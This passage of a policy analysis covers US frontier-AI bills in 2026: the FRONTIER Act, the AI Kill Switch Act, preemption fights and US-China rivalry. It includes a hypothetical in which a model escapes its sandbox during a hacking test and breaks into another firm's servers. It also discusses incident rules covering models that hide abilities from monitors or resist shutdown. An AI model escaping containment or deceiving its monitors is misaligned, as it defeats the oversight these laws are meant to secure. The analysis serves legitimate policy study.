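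| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's November plan | No bill text yet | Adds wider incident reports and audits of recursive self-improvement | No bill text yet | No bill text yet |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems costing over $100 million in computing, from companies earning at least $500 million from them | Keep the ability to shut down; report incidents within 15 days | Homeland Security, after an incident | $20 million a day |
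| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Not settled | Take reasonable precautions; admit government auditors | Not settled | Not settled |
| Cantwell's framework | Systems capable of catastrophic harm | Meet NIST standards; continuous testing; audit before release; incident reports | Not specified | Not specified |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI and superintelligence | Pause, then official approval of plans and releases | New Department of AI, at any stage | 20 years in prison; dissolution |

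### Audit or licence

The FRONTIER Act would license auditors but not models. A very large developer whose verifier found serious weaknesses could still release its model unless the commerce secretary intervened. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the developer would have to wait for official approval. An older bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, takes a similar approach. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes compulsory testing by the Energy Department before release. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists a penalty of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying.

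The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours the FRONTIER Act because it would use the expertise of private specialists and competition among them, and would involve the Commerce Department only when danger is imminent. Dean Ball's scheme of private oversight rests on similar reasoning, but it would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest companies and protect the verifiers instead, allowing victims to sue them only for wilful misconduct.

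That protection is hard to defend. Developers choose and pay their verifiers, so a lenient verifier would attract customers, and the threat of lawsuits would be one of the few things discouraging leniency. The bill relies on the department to revoke the licences of verifiers who approve unsafe models, but by then the models might already be in use.

### Disclosure or a power to stop

Disclosure lets outsiders see a problem but does not oblige a developer to fix it, so both House bills include emergency powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act before anything had gone wrong, but only against a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Under the other bill, Homeland Security could act only after an incident, though that could be as minor as a model hiding an ability from its monitors, even if it caused no damage.

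The FRONTIER Act would also limit the government. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models under export law. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer until the department relented, as Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* recounts. If the act passed, an administration would need another reason, such as espionage, to use export law this way.

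### Which department, and how new?

The Commerce Department already has NIST's technical staff and the office that controls exports. Homeland Security includes the federal cybersecurity agency, which would run Lieu's scheme and has experience handling attacks on critical infrastructure. Each department suits its bill, since the Commerce bill would supervise companies all year and Lieu's would respond to incidents.

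The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorises officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to the Act's emergency section, and Lieu's bill does not. Homeland Security could argue that its order was based on an incident that had already happened, but a developer would have a good reason to challenge the order in court.

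The FRONTIER Act would also need a new office inside the Commerce Department, led by an under secretary for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill provides for this office only in a single line among its definitions. Within 180 days the under secretary would have to write rules for safety frameworks, verifiers and model changes, and set up channels for confidential reports. The bill provides no budget for this beyond a fee to cover the cost of the register. Even the European AI Office is short of staff for similar work.

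Delay would have opposite effects under the two approaches. Under one, the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department had licensed the first one, so an administration that disliked the law could suspend its strictest duty by not licensing any. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, development would stay frozen until the new department was working, so AI companies would press the government to hurry.

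### A model escapes from an internal test

Suppose an American lab earned $600 million last year, nearly all of it from one chatbot, and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years. It has trained a successor using 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $300 million, but has not released it. During an internal test of hacking skills, the new model escapes its sealed environment and breaks into another company's servers. Engineers stop it the next day. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is $5 million.

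The FRONTIER Act would probably reach this case. The lab is a large developer, and the bill's list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control", with no minimum harm. The list exempts deception that a test was designed to provoke, but it has no such exception for loss of control. The bill does not define the term, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, reads it as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox. Representative Houchin, a cosponsor, supported that reading in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, calling an escape from a test environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The lab would have 72 hours to report the incident, as would a lab that had spent under $1 billion. The secretary probably could not suspend the model over $5 million in damage, unless the escape showed that something far worse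 was close.

The Kill Switch Act probably would not cover this model. Broadband Breakfast noted that the bill covers systems offered to others, and the lab did not offer this one. This may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because the bill defines the technology only by cost, and the lab qualifies as a company through its chatbot if the chatbot also cost more than $100 million in computing. If its $600 million in revenue came from several models that each earned less than $500 million, the bill might not apply to the lab at all.

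The bigger obstacle is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware concluded that a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in would not appear to trigger the emergency power. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the model left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the lab would say that its test counted as structured testing. Homeland Security could not change the exemption by itself, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and technology but not the definition of an incident.

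Cantwell's framework lists agents escaping secure testing environments as a catastrophic risk, and it would require labs to report losing control of agents. She has not set the thresholds that would determine whether a lab of this size has to comply. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar are discussing a duty of care, which might cover the lab's precautions during testing or might apply only to products on the market.

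The Sanders and Casar bill would have applied earlier, because its pause would have made it illegal to train the successor if it counted as advanced AI. After the pause, the lab would have had to submit its plans before training, and the department would have supervised the removal of any ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks.

If the chatbot had escaped while working for a customer, the Kill Switch Act would apply in full, and Homeland Security could order an immediate shutdown. Lieu's exclusion for testing has a sensible purpose, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and would otherwise have to report it every time they succeeded. He could limit the exclusion to misbehaviour that stays inside the test environment.

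## Why has Congress passed no frontier-AI law?

By early December 2026, neither the FRONTIER Act nor any rival bill had become law. Lawmakers were still circulating bills and drafts and had not clearly agreed on what a final text should include, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action by 9 September.

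On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to force the issue by asking the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill would have required companies selling advanced models to build in a shutdown mechanism, but left them to decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. His objection stopped only the shortcut, though Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) and others reported that the Senate had blocked the bill. The majority leader, John Thune, could still have scheduled a debate and a vote to end that debate. His deputy, John Barrasso, had said the day before that he saw no solution far enough along to get a vote.

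### Who owns the subject

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, covered research funding, cybersecurity, classroom teaching and job training as well as frontier safety. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, Saxena reported, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. In July the Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to Energy and Commerce. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is in a third committee, Homeland Security.

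The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). After the split, the FRONTIER Act has the safety duties but not this funding.

But jurisdiction explains less of the failure than it seems to. The Science Committee dealt with its eleven bills within two months of the draft's release, but they then waited for floor time, which the Republican leadership controls. If one committee had had jurisdiction over the whole subject, the safety bill might have had to wait too. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the safety bill in November and a vote on a recombined package in December.

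Some Democrats want a new committee for AI. In a letter of 19 November to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader, Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee that would "complement" the existing ones. Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, liked the idea. Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee, said he would want to see the specifics, and Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair another committee, did not endorse it. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, told AP that taking the subject away from his committee "makes no sense". On 1 December the Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader, who has not said where he stands. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own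 jurisdictions.

The Senate has already tried working around its committees once. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives and other guests. They produced a 2024 report recommending at least $32 billion in spending over three years, but no safety law. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the secrecy, which they say kept the press and the public from learning why a law might be needed. Both explanations could be right. The forums also had no power to send bills to the floor, and Hickenlooper does not say in his letter whether his select committee would have that power.

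### Floor or ceiling

The FRONTIER Act has lost more support over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, than over any other issue. Suppose Congress required developers to report every dangerous incident within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents but only 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. If the federal rule were a floor, developers would have at most 72 hours in every state, and California could keep its stricter 24-hour rule for emergencies. If it were a ceiling, states could not set stricter deadlines, so developers would have 72 hours even for emergencies in California.

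The first attempt at preemption included no federal safety rules. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a larger package, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents. The House draft of June 2026 proposed a narrower, three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI models, with federal duties in exchange.

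The FRONTIER Act is even narrower. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchasing. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the clause's targets as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three are already law, so the clause appears to cover existing statutes despite the word "new".

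Companies and their allies in Congress say they want to avoid a patchwork of fifty sets of rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, made this argument in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. So far, state approaches to frontier safety have differed little. Utah's failed 2026 bill used the same compute threshold, $500 million revenue line and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as California's law. A company that complied in California would have had to do little more in Utah than send its reports to another office.

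The stronger commercial reason for a federal ceiling is that it would remove the risk of a large state later demanding much stricter testing. A developer trains a model once and cannot sensibly train a separate one for Illinois, so one large state's rule would in practice apply to the whole country. Bradford described the same mechanism for Europe.

State lawmakers object to giving up their power to regulate in return for a promise. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to strike down other state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other safety groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards that states could add to, and urged Congress not to trade strong state laws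 for weaker federal ones.

On paper, the FRONTIER Act is stricter than California's statute because it adds licensed verifiers and emergency orders. It would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and seek fines of up to $1 million a day, so a passive administration could not stop all enforcement. But only the Commerce Department could write the rules and license the verifiers. If it did neither, states could not fill the gap with their own audit rules. Congress might also leave the law unamended for a decade while models changed every few months. These risks seem to me the best argument for a federal floor that states can exceed, even if the law is good on the day it passes.

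Trahan moved towards that position in November, when she proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Lieu is drafting a testing and auditing bill that would also set a federal floor, and he told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). A floor would make the bill somewhat less appealing to industry, because companies would have to meet both the new federal requirements and those of the strictest state.

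Meanwhile the administration has been trying to weaken state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the attempts. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

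Butler may win in court, but the administration's pressure on states has had some success without a ruling. In May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's act, the state replaced it with a weaker, notice-based law. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that the state's frontier bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent. The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The more state laws the administration can stop this way, the less reason companies have to accept federal duties in exchange for preemption.

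### What the money was for

Benzinga, citing CNBC, reported in December 2025 that AI companies were backing a super PAC with at least $100 million for the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were also lobbying to block state AI rules.

Olson's theory of collective action fits this imbalance in fundraising well. A few companies can raise $100 million in a handful of meetings. The same sum is about 30 cents for each American, but nobody could collect 30 cents from every citizen to pay for the other side of the argument.

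Olson's argument fits the results less well. Industry wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, and the Senate rejected the proposal by a margin of 98 votes. Olson might answer that state governments are also a small, organised group, with better access to senators than any AI company has. The public also has organisers. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that, after the November election, more than 50 groups asked Democratic leaders to deny committee chairs to members who take money from technology super PACs, naming Leading the Future as one.

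Critics also point to members' personal interests. Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) reported that Josh Gottheimer, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, held up to tens of millions of dollars of stock in technology companies that opposed state rules. The Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026) criticized Lieu, another co-chair, for cautioning against regulating AI quickly. Six months later Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Gottheimer has since co-written the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have federal scientists write standards for tracking and controlling AI agents. Their records are poor evidence that industry ties keep members from proposing rules, though the ties may still affect how strict the rules are.

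The largest developers do not oppose all regulation, either. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's audience in September that both the big developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside auditing requirements. If he is right, lobbying against those requirements cannot be the main reason they are not law. The companies have spent their money on the fight over who sets the rules, and that fight has delayed the requirements too.

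### The president

The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". AP's summary of its aims includes protecting children, preventing higher electricity bills, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI, but not addressing catastrophic risk. A few days before the House draft appeared in June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

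Trump's language hardened after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. It was unclear which rules he meant, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said the companies' request for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse". Two weeks later Trump signed the voluntary accord with the companies, which AP describes as leaving later regulation possible. Before the November elections he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

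Trump has not had to veto an AI safety bill, because his party's leaders controlled the floor of both chambers. On 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was more open to regulation. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that Congress "has a job to do", and reports that he thought guardrails for frontier models made sense but wanted a light touch. But several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that week, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Republican leaders had little to gain from spending weeks of floor time on a bill that would divide their members and might embarrass the president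 shortly before an election.

Trump may also have his own reason to dislike the FRONTIER Act. Its limits on emergency powers would make it harder to use export law as his administration did against Anthropic in June. He says he already has all the power he needs, and by signing the act he would give up part of it.

### The AI bills that did get votes

Congressional leaders took up electricity bills while the safety bills waited. The House expected to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act on 15 September, the day of Johnson's remarks. The act is meant to stop data centres from raising other customers' electricity bills. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that also covers data centres' power costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That margin would be enough to override a veto.

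Mayhew's theory predicts this. Voters read their electricity bills, and a senator can claim credit for a lower one. The theory also predicts that members will do a lot that takes little effort, and they have. Liccardo and 106 other Democrats signed a letter asking Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the investigations that members have promised, and its latest entries concern Nvidia's chips, Google's dealings with schools, and surveillance contractors. In his letter, Hickenlooper calls the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election.

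Kennedy's request in September looks like position-taking as well, since someone was always likely to object. But he turned down Paul's offer of a committee to study the question, saying it would cause more delay. A senator who wanted only publicity could have accepted the committee and claimed credit for it. The FRONTIER Act is also hard to explain as a bid for votes, because few constituents will ever hear of an "independent verification organisation" and preemption brought Trahan criticism from her own side.

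### The votes in January 2027

Lau and colleagues' 1 December count did not account for three House seats, so the table uses the Democrats' minimum of 259 seats. It assumes that every member votes and no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
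| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats won all three remaining House seats, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto. An override takes two thirds of those voting, so absences reduce the number of votes needed. If six Republican senators stayed away, 63 votes would be enough, and Democrats would need seven Republicans. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes however many senators turn up.

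Democrats might win the votes of four Republican senators. Kennedy and Josh Hawley have sponsored safety bills, and Thune and Cruz have been negotiating one with Amy Klobuchar. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. But the four want different things, and if Democrats need all of them, the least enthusiastic sets the terms. Overriding a veto would take seven more senators and 31 House Republicans. Five House Republicans are lead sponsors or early cosponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act or the Stop Rogue AI Act.

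In Tsebelis's terms, the president is therefore the veto player that matters most from January, and whether he would accept a bill depends on how far it preempts state law as well as how strict it is. The table adds up invented scores for three possible bills. In this example, the president dislikes federal duties on developers (−2) but values ending all state AI laws (+4) or only state frontier laws (+3). House Democrats value the duties (+3) but would mind losing all state AI laws (−5) more than losing only the frontier ones (−2).

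| Bill | President | House Democrats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties, and no state AI laws at all | +2 | −2 | Fails in the House |
| Duties as a floor, state laws stand | −2 | +3 | Veto |
| Duties, and no state frontier laws | +1 | +1 | Becomes law |

The FRONTIER Act of July resembles the bill in the bottom row, while Trahan's November version resembles the one in the middle row. Her version may only be an opening position after a big win, and Politico reported that she may go ahead without Obernolte. If she does, the bill could pass the House easily and still be far from becoming law.

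Congress could avoid a veto with fewer Republican votes than an override needs. Lawmakers could attach frontier rules to a bill the president wants, as members of both parties were trying to do in late 2026 by adding chip export controls to the annual defence bill. Trump could also keep his distance from a popular law by letting it pass without his signature, which happens if he neither signs nor vetoes a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session.

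### Is the delay prudent?

Paul's objection to the kill switch was reasonable. He asked whether doctors would have to build a shutdown mechanism into software that checks prescriptions, and argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements on it. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, prefers mandatory monitoring to a kill switch and said that AI systems are not yet at the point of seizing computers and resisting shutdown. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, wants the industry to work out its own rules first and Congress to write some of them into law.

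Colorado's experience supports them. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it two years later. A federal mistake would be harder to undo, for the reasons Tsebelis gave.

The case for waiting is strongest against the most sweeping proposals, such as an open-ended shutdown mandate or Sanders's pause on advanced development, and much weaker against incident reporting. To understand AI before regulating it, Congress needs to know how often models escape their tests, and for that it now relies on voluntary company disclosures, California's law and the press. It has already studied AI through Schumer's forums in 2023 and a 24-member House task force, led by Obernolte and Lieu, in the last Congress.

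Another prudent course would be to let the states experiment, so that Congress could copy what worked. The White House has also opposed state experiments, in Utah and in the courts.

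## Does rivalry between the United States and China prevent rules?

When the heads of leading AI companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson both cited competition with China in response. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He said the country could have guardrails but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Johnson wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", as long as the country kept its edge over China, because he said losing it would threaten national security.

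### The race argument and its replies

They argue that the country that builds the most capable AI first will gain a large and perhaps lasting advantage, and that safety rules slow down the companies that have to obey them. They say China will not slow down, so American rules would give it the advantage, and Americans would still face whatever dangers Chinese developers created. Trump added that winning would itself help with the risks. In November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explained how, calling Chinese models "dangerous" and saying that the best defence was for American labs to stay at the frontier (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

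John Thune's support for light guardrails on frontier models implies that the United States could adopt some rules without losing its lead. This is plausible, because if Chinese models trail by three to eight months, a test that delayed each American release by two weeks would use up only a small part of that lead. The delays would not accumulate if engineers worked on the next model while testers examined the last one.

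Others reply that China already regulates its own companies. It does, and unlike an American developer, a Chinese one needs official acceptance to launch a chatbot. But the checks mostly concern what chatbots write. They show that Beijing will delay a product for political reasons, though they are weaker evidence that it would slow its best laboratories for safety.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, accepts that a race is under way and wants the two countries to slow down together. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the executives that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. The race argument is a good answer to Sacks, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, just as a country would.

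### When holding back pays

A simple model shows when the race argument holds. Two countries each decide whether to regulate their frontier developers. If only one regulates, it loses an advantage worth A and its rival gains the same amount. If both or neither regulate, the balance stays the same. Every country that doesn't regulate adds a probability p of an accident that causes a loss of L in each country.

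Whatever its rival does, a country that drops its rules gains A and adds pL to its own expected losses. Dropping the rules therefore benefits the country only if A exceeds pL. If A is 10 and L is 500, in any unit, the two are equal when p is 2%. The table gives each country's expected result on either side of that point.

| | p = 1% | p = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Both regulate | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one regulates | Regulator −15, rival +5 | Regulator −25, rival −5 |
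| Neither regulates | −10 each | −30 each |

At 1%, a country does better without rules whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if its rival regulates, and −10 instead of −15 if its rival does not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries choose not to regulate and get −10, although both would get 0 if they both regulated. At 3%, each country would regulate even if the other refused, because it gets −25 by regulating alone and −30 by joining the race.

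Much of the public disagreement is about the size of these three quantities. People who say "whoever wins AI wins" treat A as enormous, and people who dismiss the dangers as "things that won't happen" treat p as almost zero. Anyone who believes both should hold back from regulating. Coxon thinks companies are building minds that may escape human control, without understanding what those minds want. On his estimate of p and L, even a very large A would not justify racing.

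Trump gave a rough size for A in November, when he told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Suppose strict rules would cost the United States $2 trillion and p is 1%. An accident would then have to cost the country more than $200 trillion, well over a year's world output, to justify regulating alone. At the same p, an accident at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion would justify rules costing at most $10 million. The race argument therefore holds easily for ordinary disasters, but it fails if something close to the end of civilisation has a real chance of happening, or if useful rules cost far less than Trump fears.

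### Distrust, inspection and cheap rules

In the model, one country's loss is the other's gain. That assumption may be wrong if, for example, the rival has too few chips to win the customers that a regulated country loses. If the rival gains nothing, neither country has a reason to abandon joint rules, and the difficulty is distrust. At p = 1%, a country that thinks its rival has an even chance of regulating expects to lose 7.5 whether or not it regulates. It should regulate if it thinks the chance is higher and hold back if it thinks the chance is lower. Talks that only build trust could then be enough to get both countries to regulate.

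If the gain is real, confidence is not enough, because a country that secretly dropped its rules would be 5 better off. Suppose that if the cheating is discovered, the country loses its advantage and its rival drops its own rules, leaving both at −10. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in three, so inspectors could miss most violations and still keep the agreement stable. But Beijing has been unwilling to let outsiders examine confidential weights and training processes, and without some access the chance of discovery may be close to zero.

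The model also assumes that every rule has the same cost. A duty to report incidents takes some staff time and barely slows developers. If it costs 1 instead of 10 and removes more than a fifth of a 1% risk, a country gains by adopting it even if the other does not. The race argument is therefore much stronger against a pause on development than against the reporting duties in the FRONTIER Act, although politicians often use it against regulation in general.

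Finally, the model has only two players and treats each government as a single actor. Real governments include people who want to sell chips to the rival and people who want to block those sales.

### China's rules and its dependence on America

Rivalry with the United States softened China's chatbot rules but did not stop them. China adopted the rules in 2023, while it was trying to catch up. If rivalry prevented rules, the country that was behind should have been the least willing to write any.

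China also depends on the United States for advanced chips. In mid-November, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the Chinese were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to build their own, and that they were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence. If Bessent is right, the United States could protect much of its lead by controlling chip exports and would lose less by regulating its own developers. His assessment is hard to reconcile with his warning that only continued speed keeps Americans safe.

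Some Chinese developers have relied on American models as well as American hardware. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. To the extent that Chinese companies copy American models, they would also slow down if American companies did, which reduces A. But China's best developers also do original work, and they would keep making progress while American companies ran tests.

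The administration's approval of chip sales to China also casts doubt on how highly it values the lead. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, Lau and colleagues report. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology, but a president who thought the winner of the race would win everything had a strong reason to refuse them.

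### Congress acts on chips first

Congress has been far more willing to restrict exports to China than to restrict what American developers can build. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had by 3 December 2026 cleared three export bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. A final vote was still to come.

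- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation above the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Lau and colleagues had described a revised text that would make the bans on sales and remote access permanent.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking exported chips, by location or through inventory checks.
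- The Match Act would extend American controls on chipmaking machines to foreign manufacturers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

A similar proposal, the Gain AI Act, failed in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support. The three current measures have better prospects partly because of a scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. But *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on 17 July that the measures were already moving into the defence bill, so the scandal probably improved their chances without creating the demand for them.

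The rivalry with China thus helps some AI laws and hinders others. It also helped a bipartisan law that speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects, which Trump signed on 3 December and presented as a way to compete with China (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). The rivalry did not prevent the same law from placing a duty on the AI industry, since it requires new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity they need or to generate their own.

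Chip controls could give governments a way to enforce joint rules, though they do not make American models any safer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a system modelled on nuclear controls. Each country would regulate training runs above a compute threshold, and an international agency would check that it did. Only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Officials could track chips through a register and random audits. One suggestion is to send chips a cryptographic challenge that they would fail to answer in time if they were busy with an undeclared training run.

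In the model, losing access to chips is a penalty C for not regulating, so a country gains by not regulating only if A exceeds pL + C. With p at 1%, any penalty above 5 would lead both countries to regulate. Belfield assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing power, and concedes that better algorithms would weaken the scheme.

The bills before Congress would not work this way. They would give Beijing no reason to change its rules, because regulating its developers would not restore China's access to American chips. A ban may also weaken the threat in the long run. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators widely expect more curbs to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. A country that makes its own advanced chips will not fear losing American ones. The Chip Security Act is more useful to Belfield's plan, since he also wants to know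 where chips are. Nvidia, which had belonged to an industry group that said tracking might be infeasible, now says it will require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can locate its processors.

### What Trump and Xi settled

The two governments agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that listed a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which is to meet again by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's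 foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The agreement did not oblige either country to restrain a developer. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Advanced chips were not up for negotiation either. Trade representative Jamieson Greer called them "crown jewels", according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

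Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Greer added that most governments have no AI department, so officials may not know whom to call. A government may also not know about incidents its own companies cause. If a Chinese developer's agent escaped from a test and attacked an American hospital, Beijing could not warn Washington unless the developer told Beijing, which it has no general duty to do. If an American agent attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington would depend on California's law and the companies' goodwill for the information. To be useful, the channel would need the kind of domestic reporting rule that Congress has not passed.

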